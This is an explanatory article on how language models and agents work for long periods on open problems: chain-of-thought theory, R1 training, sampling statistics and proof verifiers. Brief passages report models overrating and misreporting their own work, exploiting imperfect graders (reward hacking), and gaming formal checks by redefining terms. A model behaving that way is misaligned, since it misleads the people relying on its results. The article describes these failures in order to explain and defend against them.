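# Long-running language models on hard open-ended problems

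## What it means for a model to work long on an open problem

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Early models usually answered a question within seconds. Developers now let models work on a single problem for hours or days, sometimes with thousands of copies running at once. They increasingly choose open problems, which are questions to which no one has published an answer, and in 2026 such runs settled several famous ones in mathematics. Extra running time can help a language model because of how it produces text.

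### One token at a time

Models read and write *tokens*, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Most are transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formally describe how these models generate text in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. The model takes a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it as xₙ₊₁, and feeds the longer sequence back to the model. The same loop produces a one-word reply or a ten-page proof, but the proof takes many more rounds.

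In each pass, the input goes through the model's layers once, from first to last. Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the model. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer question makes the computation wider, because there is more text to process in parallel, but no deeper. A model that must answer at once can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps that build on one another, however hard the question is. Writing removes that limit because each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. An intermediate result can then go through all the layers again, and T written tokens give T passes in sequence.

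Tracking five cups through a hundred rearrangements is easy if you write down the new order after each one. He et al. trained small transformers on problems of this type, with lists of 8 to 128 items. Models that wrote down the running result solved every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Models that wrote no steps solved only short lists, though adding layers let them solve longer ones. Li et al. proved more generally that, with T intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T elementary logic gates can solve. This requires suitable internal settings, which training may not find.

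Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer a *chain of thought*. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They put eight worked examples before each test question for the model to imitate. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that answered directly gave 27, but when it wrote out the steps (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9), it got the answer right. With this method, the share of problems that Google's PaLM model solved on GSM8K, a set of such word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%.

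Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of the steps matters, or only the extra computation, by having another Google model, LaMDA, write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. LaMDA scored 6.4% on GSM8K with the dots, compared with 6.5% with no chain and 14.3% with a real one. Dots add passes but carry no intermediate result from one pass to the next. Some later experiments with filler tokens recovered part of the gain, which is compatible with the theory because not every task needs a long series of dependent steps.

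For tasks that do need a chain of thought, He and colleagues proved that no model can keep its accuracy if the chain is replaced with something unrelated to its content. They also erased the chains of openly available reasoning models on two sets of competition math problems, and accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. These drops don't show how much any particular sentence contributed, because a chain often states the answer by the time it ends, so erasing it removes the result along with the steps.

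*Inference compute*, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. A longer chain of thought or a second attempt at the same question uses more of it. Tokens are the usual rough measure, though a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A model by itself can only write text. It can request that a program be run or something be looked up, but it cannot do either itself, and it keeps no memory between calls. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, receives the results and chooses its next action. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. When the model writes a request to run a test, the harness runs the test, adds the output to the model's input and calls the model again.

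"Scaffold" and "harness" often mean the same thing, but the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that executes. Here, "harness" covers both. Two products built on the same model can behave quite differently if their harnesses differ, so an agent's test score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

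The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including the response it is writing. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The company's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of a million tokens, which Anthropic equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a measured output speed of 103 tokens a second, at which uninterrupted writing would fill the window in about two hours and forty minutes. Everything the agent reads also takes up space. An agent working for several days has to keep notes outside the window, because without them a new session starts with no record of the earlier work.

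Long runs also need a *verifier*, which is a program, model or person that judges whether a candidate solution is correct. According to the software engineer Addy Osmani in *Long-running Agents* (2026), one of the main obstacles to long runs is that models tend to grade their own work too kindly and report a task as finished when it isn't. Anthropic compares the three kinds of verifier. A program that checks answers is fast, cheap and consistent, but it can reject a valid solution that the program's author did not foresee. A model acting as judge can handle free-form text, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive.

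### Three meanings of "long"

A report that an agent "worked for eleven hours" gives only the elapsed time. It omits the number of tokens used, which is closer to the cost, and the time a skilled person would need for the same job, which measures the job's size.

In a hypothetical case, an engineering firm has a bridge simulation that gives impossible results. A skilled engineer who is new to the code would need two working days to find the fault. An agent reads the code, writes 40,000 tokens of reasoning and corrections in about seven minutes, and starts the repaired simulation. The simulation takes eleven hours to run, during which the model writes nothing. In the morning it reads the output and adds a short report. The run was long in elapsed time but used only some 4% of a million-token window, and it replaced about sixteen hours of human labour. If the firm had started 200 copies at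 once to improve its chances, the token count would have risen to eight million, but the elapsed time and the size of the task would have stayed the same.

Readers most often confuse the time an agent can work alone with the time a person would need for the same task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this figure measures difficulty, not the time an agent can work alone, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

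METR also does not count a job as a long task just because it is large. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or model calls could each solve one. METR's typical long task resembles repairing a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts would understand.

Adding up the hours of agents that run in parallel also produces a misleading number. In September 2026, OpenAI said its researchers used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or 24.8 hours of combined running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure does not establish that research output tripled.

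Human time is also an imprecise measure, because it depends on how well the person knows the project. METR bases most of its estimates on contractors who, like new hires, have little background in the particular project. In the bridge example, the person who wrote the simulation might have found the fault within a morning.

### Different kinds of open-ended work

An *open-ended task* lacks a single known answer or a fixed end point, so work on it can continue and improve. The term covers tasks that have little in common in how a model can be trained or tested on them.

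Some open problems have an unknown answer that anyone can check once it is found. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin disproved this with a computer search, which found that four are enough, since 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. A reader can confirm the sum by hand. Proofs can also be easy to check if they are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

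When the task is to make a program run faster, tests check that the output is still right and a timer supplies the score, but there is usually no way to know whether an even faster version exists. The work stops when the budget runs out or further gains are no longer worth the money.

Some work, such as a research report, can only be assessed by judgement. What counts as comprehensive, or even as correct, differs between a market survey and a scientific paper, and Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about the same piece. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

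The difference matters for training because of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the model's internal settings are adjusted towards whatever scored well. Where a program can do the scoring, developers can run this process on a huge scale. With a timer, even a small gain in speed improves the score. A check on a finished proof is less informative, because a near miss gets the same zero as nonsense. For a research report, developers need ratings from humans or from a model that stands in for them, and a model trained against a stand-in can learn to exploit the stand-in's mistakes.

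A model's strong record on problems that a computer can grade is weak evidence of how well it does work that needs a judge. As METR (2026) observes in a note on the limits of its method, anything that can be graded automatically can also be used to train models, and it is hard to write such tests without overstating how well models do real work. When METR scored agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

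### From worked examples to runs of hours

The chain-of-thought prompts of January 2022 drew step-by-step answers from models that nobody had specifically trained to reason at length. In May of that year, another group showed that the instruction to "think step by step" could produce such answers without any examples. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described o1 as a specialised extension of that trick.

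On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which became the first widely used model trained to reason at length. The company applied reinforcement learning to the model's chain of thought. According to the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more inference compute. On AIME, a demanding American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT‑4o. However, human raters did not prefer the early version on some natural-language tasks.

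Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote on the day of o1's release that the model "thinks for seconds, but we aim for future versions to think for hours", and even for weeks. His examples of results that might justify the cost, reproduced in *o1* (2024), included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

In July 2025 models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems over two days. The problems require written proofs that run to pages, and OpenAI attempted them with a general-purpose reasoning model, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. Later, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the researcher Szymon Sidor said on its podcast that the next aim was to build systems that plan, reason and experiment for hours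 or days and take over parts of research. They expected this to require far more computing power than most users have, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to build AI systems that can work on problems*.

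## Longer reasoning in a single chain of thought

OpenAI announced that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to reason at length, but did not publish the procedure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, for anyone to download, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1*. A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), followed in September. R1 is the best-documented case of a model learning to reason at length.

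### How training produces long reasoning

DeepSeek began with a model that could already continue text well but had no special training in reasoning. Developers usually start by having such a model imitate worked solutions. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this stage, because solutions written by people often leave out the checking and the false starts. The training repeated one cycle:

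1. The software draws 32 questions whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer or a programming task with tests. It instructs the model to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each question. They differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
3. A program gives an attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A second score checks the layout. Nothing grades the reasoning itself.
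4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings so that the text of the better attempts becomes more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.
5. The adjusted model receives the next 32 questions.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these rounds, or about 5.3 million attempts.

In step 4, the algorithm compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same question. If rᵢ is the score of attempt i, its weight in the adjustment is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 scores. If four attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all sixteen fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The training questions therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

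Answers grow longer even though no part of the score rewards length, probably because attempts at hard questions that happen to include a check or a second approach are right more often, and each round of training makes such attempts more common. Training reinforces every token of a successful attempt, useful or not, which may be one source of the padding in these models' reasoning.

This method depends on how reliably answers can be checked. DeepSeek left proofs out of the training questions because it had no dependable way to grade them automatically. It also avoided neural networks as graders for reasoning tasks. When it trained the model against a neural network that scored helpfulness, the scores kept rising while the model's results in programming contests fell.

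### R1 before and after

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems, with one attempt at each, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, reaching thousands of tokens. After 8,200 rounds of training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. The gains came mostly on hard problems. In MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%.

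R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and several more stages of training. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems and about 75% of the 2025 ones, which came out after its training.

R1 also adjusts the length of its reasoning to the question. It uses fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, it averaged 8,793 tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the 366 problems. GPT‑4o, which has no such training, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

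R1 and GPT‑4o differ in much more than the length of their answers. DeepSeek-V3 is a closer comparison because it shares R1's base model but is not a reasoning model. V3 solved 39.2% of the 2024 AIME problems, about half of R1's share. The gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, where V3 scored 42.0% and R1 scored 49.2%. DeepSeek explains that it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because software tests take a long time to run.

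Reinforcement learning built on a base model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this earlier training with supplying plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This may be why the reinforcement learning was cheap. DeepSeek puts the cost for R1-Zero at about $202,000 in chip rental, on top of the much larger cost of the base model.

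### What the extra tokens do

One chain that DeepSeek published, from an intermediate version of R1, shows several uses of the extra text. The problem concerns n positive numbers a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 17. Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of the terms √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²), and the task is to find the one n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

The model first treats each term as the hypotenuse of a right triangle and works out that the vertical sides add up to n². It doesn't find a way to finish the geometric argument, so it switches to calculus. This gives each aₖ as a multiple of 2k − 1, and the model uses the n² from the geometric attempt to find the multiple. It arrives at Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289), writes that this seems too simple, and rechecks its steps without finding a mistake. It then factors 289, obtains n = 12, and confirms that 12⁴ + 289 = 145².

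The chain let the model store an intermediate result, try a second approach and check its work before answering. A model can't delete tokens it has already written, so it fixes an error by writing a correction later in the chain, and it reads both versions on later passes.

DeepSeek tried to measure the habit of checking by counting ten words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", in R1-Zero's output. The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent after about 8,000 rounds, which the company calls an "aha moment". These counts are limited evidence of more checking, because the surge came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and a longer answer has more room for any word. Counting words also can't show whether a check found anything.

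### Why each gain costs more than the last

When OpenAI announced o1, it plotted the model's accuracy against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The points rose in a nearly straight line, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points.

This pattern can arise when a test mixes problems that need very different amounts of reasoning, even though on any single problem the model either has enough tokens to solve it or doesn't. For example, a test might have 100 problems in ten equal groups. Problems in the first group take 1,000 tokens each, those in the second take 2,000, those in the third take 4,000, and so on up to 512,000. Each doubling of the token budget then lets the model solve one more group, which adds ten points to the score.

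At $8 per million tokens, giving each of the 100 problems a budget of 16,000 tokens costs $12.80 in total and solves 50 of them. Solving all 100 takes 512,000 tokens each, or about $410, so twice the score costs 32 times as much. A model that stops as soon as it has an answer would cost about $82 for the full set, with half of that spent on the last ten problems. The straight line ends when the test has no harder group left to solve, or when the remaining problems can't be solved with more tokens alone.

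### Finding an idea and carrying it out

More tokens in the same attempt may help less than a fresh start. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a proof may be unfinished. The model may not have found a workable strategy (discovery), or it may have one and need more text to complete the proof (execution).

Researchers gave four models 57 olympiad problems, 35 of them from contests held in 2026. The models worked in up to eight consecutive blocks of 200,000 tokens, and alternately criticised and revised their proofs. This is more structured than one uninterrupted chain of thought, but each attempt stayed within a single session and built on its earlier text. To measure execution separately from finding a strategy, the researchers repeated the runs with a hint of at most 25 words that outlined a correct strategy.

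With the hint, GPT‑5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within the first block and 168 by the eighth, so it rarely needed more blocks once it had the idea. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 in the first block and 153 by the eighth, so in many attempts it had a good strategy but was still working out the proof when the first block ended.

Let α be the chance that the model finds a workable strategy in any given block, and ε(ℓ) the chance that it has finished the proof within ℓ blocks, counting the one in which it found the strategy. The chance of a proof within K blocks is then

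s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ ε(K − k + 1), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Each term is the chance that the strategy first appears in block k, multiplied by the chance that the remaining blocks are enough to complete it.

With α = 0.1 and a budget of two blocks, one long attempt and two short ones both succeed 19% of the time if the model always finishes within the block in which it finds the strategy. If it finishes within one block only half the time but always within two, the long attempt succeeds 14.5% of the time and the two short ones 9.75%. If half of its strategies never lead to a proof and the rest always do within the block in which it finds them, the short attempts succeed slightly more often, 9.75% of the time against 9.5%, because a restart can find a different strategy.

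Hasan and colleagues used the short runs and the hinted runs to predict how many of the 171 long, unaided attempts would succeed. For Opus, their predictions were typically off by 2.9 attempts, compared with 7.2 for a formula that treats every block as a fresh chance. For GPT‑5.5, the simpler formula was typically off by only 2.4 attempts, and adding execution did not improve it.

The best policy also differed between models. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, always continuing produced an average of 9.7 fewer solved attempts at each decision point than choosing the better option for each problem, and always restarting produced 0.6 fewer. For Opus, the losses were 2.2 and 3.1, so continuing was the better rule. Poor self-criticism may partly explain Muse's difficulty. An attempt could end early if two reviews in a row found no gap, and 38 of Muse's 171 unaided attempts ended this way without producing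 a valid proof, compared with four for Opus and none for GPT‑5.5.

Another model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, graded the proofs, and a panel of olympiad medallists agreed with its grades on 48 of the 50 they checked. The study can't show whether long reasoning ever does harm, because it counts a valid proof at the end of any block as a success even if the model later spoils it.

### Small errors in long exact calculations

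Some tasks require a long series of steps in which one slip ruins the result. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models, including o3, R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on puzzles of this kind. The model sees a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and must give a series of swaps of neighbouring items that produces a target order. GPT‑4o solved 78% of the puzzles needing ten swaps, 34% of those needing thirty, and fewer than 10% of those needing more than fifty. Accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. Guo, Wu and Yiu call this point the deterministic horizon.

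Small error rates can produce such a drop. If each step has a constant 2% chance of error, half of all chains contain an error after about 35 steps. GPT‑4o's results fit better if that chance starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step, in which case half of all chains contain an error after 22 steps. At that rising rate, only chains of one or two steps have at least a 95% chance of being error-free.

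The proposed cause is that *attention*, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens, spreads over more text as the chain grows, making the current state of the list harder to pick out. In five openly available models, Guo, Wu and Yiu found that accuracy was lower where attention was more spread out. They acknowledge that accuracy and the spread of attention both change with the length of the puzzle, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

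They also argue that the architecture limits performance, since further training on 5,000 ideal solutions improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. That test used one small model, Llama‑3.1‑8B. But the much smaller transformers that He and colleagues trained specifically to write out such steps handled lists of up to 128 items, so at least part of the limit seems to come from training.

Tools made a much larger difference. On puzzles of more than twenty swaps, the models solved 17 to 42% by reasoning alone and 76 to 94% when they could call a program. The program solved the whole puzzle, so this gain is the most a tool could add. Even so, an agent that can run code has little reason to work through dozens of exact steps in prose.

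### Does length cause the failures?

Guo, Wu and Yiu write that extended reasoning causes the failures they observed. Their main result doesn't establish this, because puzzles that need more swaps are harder as well as longer. In a more direct test, they gave models the same puzzles and told them to reason at greater length. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, which is too little to count as a real benefit but gives no sign of harm.

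*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has the same ambiguity. Its benchmark has 115 tasks about formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In a typical task, the model simulates a simple abstract machine reading the string "abba", then reports how many steps the machine took and how it ended. The tasks fall into five classes based on the type of machine, from those with a small fixed memory to those that can carry out any computation. The best of the twelve models, o3, got 27.8% of the tasks completely right, while ordinary programs solve them all in under a millisecond.

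For ten of the models, Dong and colleagues compared the time spent on each task with the share of its parts that the model got right. In 46 of the 50 combinations of model and task class, the model tended to do worse on tasks it spent longer on. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to −0.54 for o3 and from +0.08 to −0.51 for GPT‑5. They interpret long reasoning as a sign that the model is struggling, and report that some of the longest answers loop through the same failed steps.

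Answer length and accuracy can be expected to correlate negatively even if every extra token helps. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens on easy problems and solves 95% of them, and writes 20,000 on hard ones and solves 40%. Across the whole test, long answers fail more often, but the model might solve only 10% of the hard problems if it had to stop at 5,000 tokens. R1's token counts show that reasoning models write more on harder problems, so a comparison across problems mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty.

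To separate the two, researchers have to vary the length while keeping the problem the same. Dong and colleagues did this with one model, DeepSeek‑V3.1, by switching on its long-reasoning mode. Average accuracy rose from 12.5% to 13.9%. It rose from 5.8% to 20.8% on the simplest class of tasks and fell on the other four. No class has more than 29 tasks, which means a single task moves a class's score by at least three points, so the drops of one to six points could be chance. Together, these tests give little reason to think that length itself does much damage, although it can waste a lot of computation. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its own model reasons too long about simple questions and sometimes gets stuck on a wrong line of argument.

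The findings also cover different generations of models. The swap-puzzle and formal-language studies tested models up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5, and the failures occurred in conditions without tools. The swap-puzzle study also ran its reasoning models at medium effort. The olympiad study used newer models, which could run code and had up to 1.6 million tokens for each attempt. None of the three studies included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT‑6.2 Astra, so the limit of 19 to 31 exact steps applies to older models working without tools.

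## Many attempts and a way to choose among them

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways of using inference compute by where the extra tokens go. A system can extend a single attempt, as in the chains described so far. It can sample many complete attempts independently and choose among them at the end. Or it can search over partial solutions by scoring unfinished attempts, continuing the promising ones and dropping the rest.

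Search saves the tokens that sampling uses to finish hopeless attempts. But it may drop every beginning that leads to a correct answer, and then no amount of computation on the remaining ones can produce one. Dropping a beginning is safe only if a check can prove that it can't lead to a correct answer, as when a half-filled sudoku grid already has two sevens in one row. Models that score partial solutions generally can't prove this. Many systems combine sampling and search. The experiments by Hariri and colleagues cover sampling and choosing among attempts, so they don't show whether search gets better results with the same budget.

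### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers call the chance that at least one succeeds *pass@k*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 300 attempts.

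As with longer reasoning, the mix of easy and hard problems in a benchmark changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of success per attempt on half of the problems and a 0.1% chance on the other half.

| Attempts per problem | Easier half solved | Harder half solved | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 55% |
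| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |

If every problem had a 5% chance of being solved on each attempt, a hundred attempts would solve more than 99% of them. In the mixed benchmark, a hundred attempts solve the easier half, and all further progress comes from problems that need about a thousand attempts each.

Real benchmarks contain problems of widely varying difficulty, including some that a model almost never solves. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined data from Brown and colleagues, whose 2024 paper drew attention to repeated sampling. On each problem, the chance of failure shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, k, as the formula predicts. But the share of the benchmark left unsolved shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts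 only halve that share.

The curve rises slowly because the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with a success chance below about 1/k. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows this kind of power law only if the benchmark has a suitable tail of very hard problems. Without that tail, the curve rises faster. This happened when researchers repeatedly tried to get Meta's Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, because the model answered every request within the allowed number of attempts.

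### Where to spend the next attempt

In the mixed benchmark above, a team that stays with each problem until the model solves it needs 10 attempts on average for an easier problem and 1,000 for a harder one. With 5,050 attempts, it can expect to solve about ten problems. If it instead gives 5,050 different problems one attempt each, it can expect to solve about 255.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, proved that this second policy is the best way to distribute independent attempts to solve as many problems as possible when nobody knows in advance which are easy. Each unsolved problem gets one attempt per round. The policy works because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. After 50 failures on a randomly chosen problem from the mixed benchmark, the chance of success on the next attempt has fallen from 5% to about 0.15%.

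A mathematician who wants the answer to one famous question gains nothing from this policy and, without knowing p, must decide how long to keep trying. If every attempt so far has failed, the standard estimate of pass@k is zero for every k, but according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), this doesn't make the true probability zero. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt will fail a hundred times in a row 37% of the time, which is the same record a model with no chance would have.

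### Votes and scores

A correct attempt is of little use until someone or something recognises it. Pass@k doesn't measure this step. It counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is right, so on a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, blind guessing has a pass@80 above 99.9%.

Hariri and colleagues measured the difference on 120 competition problems with short answers. They collected 80 responses to each problem from each of 20 configurations of openly available models. For the median configuration, the share of problems with at least one correct response rose from 56% with one response to 82% with 80. For the strongest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, it rose from 76% to 92%. But submitting only Qwen3's most common answer to each problem raised accuracy to only 78%.

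A majority vote of this kind (strictly a plurality vote, since the winner may have less than half) works only if software can match the answers with one another and the correct answer is the most common. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Neither condition is likely to hold on an open problem. Two proofs of the same theorem rarely match, and if only one attempt in a hundred is correct, any wrong answer that appears twice among those hundred gets more votes than the correct one.

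A scoring model rates each attempt separately, and the system submits the one with the highest score. This can in principle pick out a single correct attempt without any agreement between attempts, but only if the model scores correct attempts higher than wrong ones. Choosing the highest score also favours attempts that the model overrates, and a larger set of attempts contains more of them. When Hariri and colleagues selected the Qwen3 response to which Qwen3 itself gave the highest average token log-probability, accuracy fell from 76% with one response to 66% with 80 responses.

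They had better results with a newer Qwen model as the judge. It graded each response's understanding of the problem, reasoning and conclusion without seeing the correct answer. They tested it on 186 other competition problems, with 80 responses per problem from each of four model setups. The judge's selections still scored 8 to 16 percentage points below pass@80, the share of problems with at least one correct response among the 80. For OpenAI's gpt‑oss‑20b at medium effort, pass@80 was 92%, and the judge picked a correct response for 76% of the problems.

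Proofs are harder to judge than short answers. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, gave a small Qwen3 model 204 competition proofs that people had graded. With a general-purpose instruction, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. A stricter instruction, taken from an olympiad-solving agent, raised that share to 58%, but the model then rejected 13% of the correct proofs.

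Reinforcement learning also made the judge better at grading proofs, but brought no clear improvement on a second test, which measured how many of the solutions the judge accepted had the right final answer. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect the judge mostly learned to notice poor style, such as missing justifications, rather than mathematical errors.

They also showed that a test of judges can easily mislead. On one set of 292 proofs, they tried a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three dashes in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT‑4.1. The models that wrote the proofs often got geometry problems wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which were right more often than the others, used dashes to separate sections.

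### Formal checkers and human readers

A formal checker such as Lean requires an exact statement of the problem and a proof in which every step is explicit, so the style of the writing does not affect the result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses one for a benchmark of 68 open problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The benchmark's checker compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's standard axioms, and replays the whole proof in an isolated environment. Without such precautions, a model could redefine a term to make the conjecture trivially true, and searching over many attempts makes it more likely to find such loopholes.

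On open problems, Lean's main weakness is that it can reject correct mathematics. A good argument may rely on standard results missing from Lean's library, and the model then has to formalize them, which may take more work than the argument itself. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) uses two agents. One writes and revises a proof in ordinary language, and the other translates it into Lean and fills the gaps.

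Some problems ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, which a short program can test, though the program can be unreliable. Adamczewski and Bloom report that another benchmark of open problems dropped two questions in July 2026 because their checkers would not reliably recognise a correct solution. If the object doesn't exist, no attempt can pass, and the benchmark's makers estimate that 10 to 40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason. When a problem is stated as a conjecture in Lean, a model can instead prove that the conjecture is false.

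Human readers can assess arguments that nobody has formalised, and can judge whether a result is new and interesting, but they need expertise and a great deal of time. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Testing a new system would take the same effort. Readers also make mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the people who graded one large collection of competition proofs were about 90% accurate.

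### Generate, verify, revise

A system that only selects among attempts discards a proof with one repairable gap. Many systems therefore return the verifier's criticism to the model and prompt it to revise the proof.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, published a version that requires no training. The same model does every job, under different instructions:

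1. It drafts a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used its full allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens here, and the drafts were generally poor.
2. It reviews and improves the draft, with a fresh allowance of tokens.
3. Acting as verifier, it checks each step and writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification.
4. It may review the report and delete complaints that are themselves mistaken.
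5. It revises the proof and returns to step 3.

The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious faults persist.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok‑4 or GPT‑5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In an earlier test by MathArena, a group that tests models on recent competitions, the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem, chose their own best, and scored between 21% and 38%. The comparison does not control for computation, because the pipeline can repeat both the cycle and the entire procedure. MathArena later ran the published code on a university contest held after the code was released. The pipeline scored 94.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

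All three models failed on the sixth olympiad problem, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini found the obvious arrangement of 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that this was the minimum, using a false claim about where tiles can lie. The true minimum is 2,112, so the model needed a different arrangement, and no repair to its proof could have worked.

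### Training the verifier

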